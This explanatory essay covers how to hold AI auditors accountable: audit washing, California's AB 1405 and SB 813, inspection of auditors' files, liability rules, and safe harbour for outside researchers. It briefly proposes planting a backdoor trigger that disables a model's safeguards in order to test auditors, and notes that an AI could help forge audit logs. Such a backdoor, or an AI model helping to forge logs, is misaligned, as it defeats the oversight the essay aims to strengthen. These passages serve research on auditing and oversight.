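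An audit can make it harder for people harmed by an AI system to know whether to blame the developer. Terzis and colleagues warn that Europe's new technology laws, which divide the checking among companies, auditors and regulators, can leave accountability "diluted across a complicated value chain". An audit is supposed to add someone who must answer for a failure. That works only if careless auditors can be punished and the company stays responsible for its product, however good the audit looks.

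### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to give a false impression that a system is sound, and it doesn't require lying. For example, Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" based on a method that the American Civil Liberties Union had used. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that this did not address how the company had collected its photographs of faces, a practice over which it faced legal action in several places.

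Audit washing is most likely when the company controls the scope of the audit and can leave out whatever looks worst. It is also more likely when readers see the result but not the criteria or exclusions, and when nobody checks the auditor's work afterwards. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, add that auditors under contract may cater to their clients' interests.

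A less obvious condition is that customers, regulators or courts reward a company for having an audit, whatever the auditor found. Under New York City's hiring law, for example, an employer can comply even if the audit it posts has terrible results. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

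A company can misquote an honest audit, so disciplining auditors will not prevent every misleading claim. The engagement agreement could forbid the company from advertising the audit's conclusion without stating its scope and exclusions, and let the auditor publicly correct any misuse. These terms would have helped ORCAA, whose client HireVue was accused of misrepresenting the auditor's report.

### Six ways to discipline an auditor

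| Tool | What happens to a bad auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The state removes the auditor from a public list | Somebody usually has to complain first |
| Revocable designation | The auditor loses an official title | The loss hurts only if clients want the title |
| Accreditation | A professional body withdraws its approval | The body may depend on the auditors' fees |
| File inspection | Public inspectors read the working papers and order corrections or penalties | A tidy file can support a wrong conclusion |
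| Repeat audit | A second team gets a different result | It costs more, and honest auditors can disagree |
| Civil liability | A court orders the auditor to pay damages | Victims must trace their harm to the auditor's mistake |

California's AB 1405 relies on registration. Under the text that CalMatters publishes, an auditor pays a yearly fee and gives the state its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure. The law requires auditors to assign competent staff, but the state does not test their competence when they register. The registry must also carry a notice that California does not endorse the auditors on it.

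Registered auditors may not audit their own work, and they must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the auditee with real responsibility for the matter being audited. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans this only while the audit is under way, so an auditor can submit a favorable report and apply for a job with the auditee soon afterward.

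Enforcement starts with a complaint. The state agency may then investigate, and it can remove the auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. But the law requires auditors to give their reports only to the company they audit, so few outsiders will be able to spot a bad one. The people who could spot one mostly work for the auditor or for the audited company, which has little reason to complain about a favorable report. Lawmakers seem to have anticipated this, because the law bars auditors from punishing employees who report them.

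Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they follow their own professional standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates them, so an accounting firm and a specialist AI evaluator could make the same mistake and answer to different bodies.

SB 813 adds the title of independent verification organisation, which the state can suspend or withdraw. The law lists six grounds for the agency to consider, including misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Another ground is failure to follow "appropriate standards", but it is still undecided which standards are appropriate. A June version of the bill would have created a commission to write safety standards for AI systems, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, but the final law does not include one.

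No company in California has to hire an IVO, so losing the designation hurts an auditor only to the extent that clients value it. The threat of losing it would be far stronger if the law also required companies to use a designated auditor. Kalkar and colleagues report that a bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a licence if the auditor's methods become obsolete, which could happen within a year in this field. California's list of grounds doesn't include this one. Kalkar and colleagues also want each designation to cover a particular kind of work, so that an organisation approved to evaluate classroom tutors could not automatically evaluate hacking skills.

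Accreditation usually comes from a professional body, though some regulators use it too. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor certifies a food supplier that is later linked to a disease outbreak, or if the auditor refuses to hand over records. The outbreak rule gives auditors a strong reason to be careful. A similar rule would be harder to apply fairly to AI, because a model can cause harm through a use that no auditor was asked to examine.

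### Inspecting the auditors' files

The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for both audits and consulting. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors check the work of firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It would be a nonprofit that could pay private-sector salaries, fine auditors and revoke their credentials, and the government would approve its standards.

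In the inspections Kalkar and colleagues describe, the oversight body would examine a random selection of audits, the most consequential ones, and any that drew a credible complaint. It would accept each audit, accept it with corrections, or call it materially deficient. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the auditor would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop the auditor from taking new work.

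Inspectors who select audit files only at random can miss many bad audits. Suppose a firm does 40 audits a year and four of them rest on missing or invented evidence. If inspectors pick five files at random, they have a 43% chance of including at least one of the four, and if they pick ten, a 70% chance. But there are so few frontier developers that inspectors could read every file on them each year.

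There is decent evidence that inspections improve audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than auditors it was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A second study found that inspections pushed lower-quality auditors out of the market. The board agrees not to publish certain defects if an audit firm fixes them within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix them, but clients and investors may never learn which firms had problems.

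Auditors can deceive inspectors too. In 2022 Britain's Financial Reporting Council fined KPMG £14.4 million because its staff had given the council's inspectors false documents about two audits. One was an audit of Carillion, a construction company that later collapsed. When the inspectors' questions exposed a gap in the audit file, staff wrote up meeting minutes to fill it and passed them off as records from the original audit. The forgery came to light because KPMG reported it.

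An inspector of AI audits should ask for original logs with their timestamps as well as finished documents. Forging a convincing log of 10,000 model queries takes more effort than forging meeting minutes, though an AI model could help. Whistleblowers also need protection, because colleagues are often the only people who know that a document was backdated.

Even a perfect audit file shows only that the auditor did the work it describes, so an oversight body could also test whether auditors catch real problems. Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, preferably hidden among ordinary cases so that staff do not know which are tests. For AI, the testers could plant a known fault in a model, such as a trigger phrase that switches off its safeguards, and count how many auditors find it.

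### Repeat audits

A second audit can catch errors that the first audit's report doesn't show. Brundage and colleagues suggest that another auditor repeat some audits with the same access, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. Repeat audits also expose companies that have not kept their word. Outside researchers audited Facebook's job and housing advertisements several times, and according to Raji and colleagues, the later audits found that discrimination had continued after the company suggested it was over.

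Two auditors can disagree without either being careless. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. No AI auditor should lose its licence over a single disagreement until there are figures for how often competent AI auditors disagree.

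### Who pays when an audit is wrong

Lawmakers have to decide whether people harmed by an AI system can sue its auditor, and whether an audit should help the company in court. Kalkar and colleagues report that a US federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. They also report that companies verified under Connecticut's pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

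The first argument for legal immunity is that an auditor's liability could far exceed its fee. An auditor paid $500,000 to test a model might face a claim for $50 million. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. A company might also sue over an honest report that caused its share price to fall. Small nonprofit evaluators could not afford the legal costs even if they won.

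The drawback is that "wilful misconduct" is a very demanding standard. An auditor that skipped half the tests out of laziness, or believed everything the developer claimed, could unintentionally cause great harm and owe the victims nothing. The draft would give IVOs this protection before anyone knows how competent they are.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the audited company can sue over a harsh report, and a reason to be strict if victims can sue over a careless pass. A sensible rule would protect auditors fully against suits by the company over findings made in good faith, but leave them partly liable to people who relied on a negligent pass. A cap on damages, perhaps at ten times the audit fee, would keep small evaluators in business.

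Even capped liability can make auditors too cautious. Albert suspected that European auditors gave no conclusion on platforms under investigation partly because they feared legal challenge. American auditors could respond to lawsuits in the same way, by writing reports too cautious to rely on.

Connecticut's benefit has a reasonable purpose. Companies that take part voluntarily need something in return, and a jury deciding whether a company was careful ought to know that independent experts examined its system. The benefit might also make products safer if companies fixed problems in order to pass.

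This benefit disadvantages people the system has harmed, who had no say in who did the verification or what it covered. The experts may have checked a different risk, or a version that the company has since replaced. Brundage and colleagues warn that broader liability shields could let companies get "something for nothing" by submitting to shallow audits. They think the argument for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that even the best precautions could not have prevented.

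California chose a more neutral rule. Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This seems better, because a company could use the audit to show that it took care, and a victim could point to a warning in it that the company ignored. Oddly, the rule mentions only that an audit took place, not what it found, so courts will have to insist on reading the report.

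The worst outcome would combine immunity for the auditor with a strong defence for the developer. The family of the man with the heart attack would lose against the developer because of the audit, and could not sue the auditor who got it wrong. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap. A simple way to avoid it is to keep somebody else liable for the same harm whenever a law reduces one party's liability because of an audit.

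### What "Outsider Oversight" found in other industries

Other industries have long faced most of these questions. Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit schemes, from software quality to nursing homes, and reviewed research on which features work. In all six schemes where the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor needed accreditation or similar recognition. New York City lets employers choose their auditors, which is the riskiest part of the usual arrangement, without requiring the usual safeguard of accreditation or similar recognition.

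All of the third-party schemes gave auditors some access to information that outsiders could not see. Only two of the ten required auditors to rotate, and only three required public disclosure. The studies of what works came from many fields:

| Feature | What the research found |
|---|---|
| Customers choose the inspector | Car owners moved to lenient emissions testers, and testers who failed cars lost business |
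| Inspectors sell other services | Emissions testers with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed |
| Inspectors know the auditee | In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before |
| Mandatory rotation | Mixed results; some sign of a "fresh look" in the first two years |
| Unannounced visits | Better information about care in nursing homes; patients at 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner wards around inspections |
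| Stricter licensing | Little or no effect on the quality of accountants and dentists; mixed results for teachers |
| Publishing results | Food businesses complied more in one study, but other disclosure schemes had no effect |

The evidence is strongest on who chooses and pays the auditor, where findings from several industries match those of the Gujarat experiment, and weakest on publication. Restaurant grades, for example, were inflated and inconsistent, and grading took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. The evidence on detailed rules is mixed. Belgian financial auditors made fewer errors under stricter rules, but other research suggests that very detailed standards encourage box-ticking and weaken auditors' judgment in unusual cases.

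Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to licensing by the state. They argue that licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work, just when demand for AI auditors is likely to grow. Accreditation also leaves room for public oversight. This is a fair reading of the studies of licensing, but those studies mostly tested the requirements for entering a profession. They provide much less evidence about the power to remove somebody for bad work, which is the main attraction of a licence for AI auditors.

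The researchers acknowledge other limits to the comparison. They selected the evidence from many fields, concentrated on the United States and counted government inspections as audits. Features may also depend on each other. For instance, deep access may achieve little if the auditor fears losing the client. The researchers conclude that an audit may be no better than an internal one when the auditee chooses it, pays for it and sets its scope, and there is little follow-up. Despite the limits, that conclusion fits the platform audits well.

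### Protection for uninvited researchers

Oversight bodies can discipline the auditors that companies hire, but they do little to protect people who investigate without a company's invitation. These outsiders have found some of the most serious problems, and companies can use legal pressure to try to stop them. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview subpoenaed civil society groups that had criticised it.

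AI companies can also close a researcher's account, which draws less publicity. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that none of the seven leading developers whose policies were reviewed fully protected outside safety research. The terms of service for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow people to bypass safeguards, even to check for threats to national security. Security researchers who looked for ordinary software flaws had better protection at the time, from both company policies and the US Department of Justice. Some AI developers may have improved their policies since then.

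A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues want one that covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, provided researchers report flaws responsibly, do not misuse sensitive information and obey other laws. Researchers would have to show that they met these conditions if anyone later disputed it. A company could offer this immediately by changing its terms of service, but a legal safe harbour would be more secure because the company could change its terms back after an embarrassing report.

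Companies can reasonably object that criminals would also claim to be researchers. The conditions mostly address this, since anyone who steals data or sells an attack would lose the protection. But a company's software may not be able to tell a careful tester from an attacker at the time. The company could suspend the account first and restore it within a few days if the person turns out to be a researcher, which is annoying but much better than a permanent ban.

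### Civil society and the people affected

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers at research organisations a legal right to request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues want campaign groups and investigative journalists to have similar rights. They point out that the EU's AI Act gives neither researchers nor civil society access to data or models, so a group studying a welfare algorithm has fewer rights than one studying a social network.

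Raji and colleagues agree that access only for academics is too narrow, because academics look for novel results, while a tenants' group may just need to know whether a screening tool rejects its members unfairly. Raji had earlier proposed that the US Federal Trade Commission use its legal powers to obtain data and share it with certified auditors (Stanford HAI, *Radical Proposal*, 2021). A national system for reporting incidents would help the auditors decide what to examine first.

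Affected people often notice a problem before any auditor does. Research cited by Raji and colleagues found that complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. But not everyone with a problem complains. Residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets, and someone rejected by a hiring algorithm may not know that the algorithm exists. An oversight body that acted only on complaints would therefore neglect some of the people who most need it.

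It could compensate by also sampling at random and asking community groups what to look for. Seats on its board would give these groups some power over the auditors, as well as a chance to comment. Brundage and colleagues want many of the board's members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, but they do not reserve places for affected people.

### A private market under public supervision

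Supporters of private auditing argue that governments would struggle to find the necessary skills, because frontier models change every few months, the people who understand them are expensive, and governments hire slowly. Private auditors can pay market salaries, specialise and try new methods. The state then needs only enough expertise to approve the standards, inspect a sample of the work and remove auditors who fail. One supervisor with strong powers can improve every audit in the market, including those it never reads, because auditors don't know which ones it will inspect.

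A private market could also work across borders. A developer in California may not want a French ministry to inspect its models, and a French developer may not want a US agency to inspect its own, but both governments might trust auditors supervised by a shared body. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint members to that body's board.

Financial auditing is the main precedent. Supervision appears to have improved audits there, but Congress created the supervisor only after the Enron scandal. No comparable body exists yet for AI, so the market for AI audits is growing without the supervision that is supposed to make it trustworthy.

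### Direct government inspection

Government inspectors have no client to lose. They can demand access, see classified intelligence about threats and pass their findings straight to somebody who can stop a release. If they fail, voters can remove the politicians responsible, a power voters don't have over accounting firms. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a team of a few hundred inspectors might be enough. Governments already inspect nursing homes and clinical trials, which are far more numerous.

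Some AI leaders accept part of this argument. According to the California committee's analysis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that governments should regulate frontier models like aircraft and block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. But he wants qualified third parties to do the testing, so his plan would combine parts of both approaches.

Governments have also missed problems. Independence from the auditee is valuable, but it does not give an auditor skill or curiosity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face recognition regularly for years, but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*. The FDA has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks for medical AI, according to Raji and colleagues. Public inspectors also answer to politicians who may favour or dislike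 particular companies.

### The burden-of-proof objection

Some critics reject the choice between private and public testers, because both leave a developer free to proceed until somebody proves its model is dangerous. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes this case against evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The essay argues that developers should have to prove their work is safe before they continue, given a risk of this kind.

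According to the essay, evaluators reverse this by taking on the job of finding the danger. They work with donated or public money, in whatever time the developer allows, and their presence makes the developer look responsible. Yet they cannot certify that a system is safe, even if they find nothing. The British AI Security Institute states that its goal is "not to designate any system as 'safe.'" The critic also believes that evaluations have drawn money and talent away from campaigns for binding laws.

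One reader commented that the burden of proof usually starts with the public, since lawmakers have to be persuaded to regulate. American drug companies could once sell almost anything. The rules became stricter in stages, and Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in 1962 only after a disaster and a public outcry. Another reader argued that lawmakers can hardly require tests that nobody has invented, so evaluators' work helps make regulation possible.

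The essay's claim that no regulation requires outside audits is also out of date, at least in Illinois. But its complaint about consequences is still persuasive, since the Belfer Center could document only one case in which an adverse finding led to binding action.

The objection is about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Drug companies must prove their case, and outside experts check the proof, so third-party assessment can work with the burden of proof on either side. A law that made an audit a condition of release and treated "insufficient evidence" as a reason to wait would place that burden on the developer, even if the auditors and tests stayed the same.

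### What evidence would separate these views

The choice between private and public auditors depends partly on who finds more problems, which an oversight body could test. It could prepare 40 copies of a model, plant a dangerous fault in 20 of them, and give teams of auditors equal time and access. Some teams would be private auditors paid by the developer, some private auditors paid from a common fund, and some government auditors. If the teams paid by the developer missed more faults than those paid from the fund, the source of payment would be the likely cause. If both private groups beat the government teams, the argument that private auditors are more skilled would look much stronger. The test should also count false alarms, because a team that flagged every copy would miss no faults. No published trial seems to have compared auditors in this way.

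Researchers could check real audits against regulators' later decisions. The European Commission investigates many of the duties that platform auditors have already examined, so researchers could count how often auditors gave a positive conclusion before the Commission found that the platform had broken the law. For now this comparison would provide little evidence, because auditors often gave no conclusion on those duties.

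Evidence can settle less of the dispute over the burden of proof. If the best auditors missed many of the planted faults, a clean report would be a poor reason to release a dangerous model, and the critics' case would be stronger. But developers would have to use much the same tests to prove their models safe, so a stricter rule might mean that nobody could release such a model for years. Some people would accept that delay to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, while others would object because it would also delay medical research.
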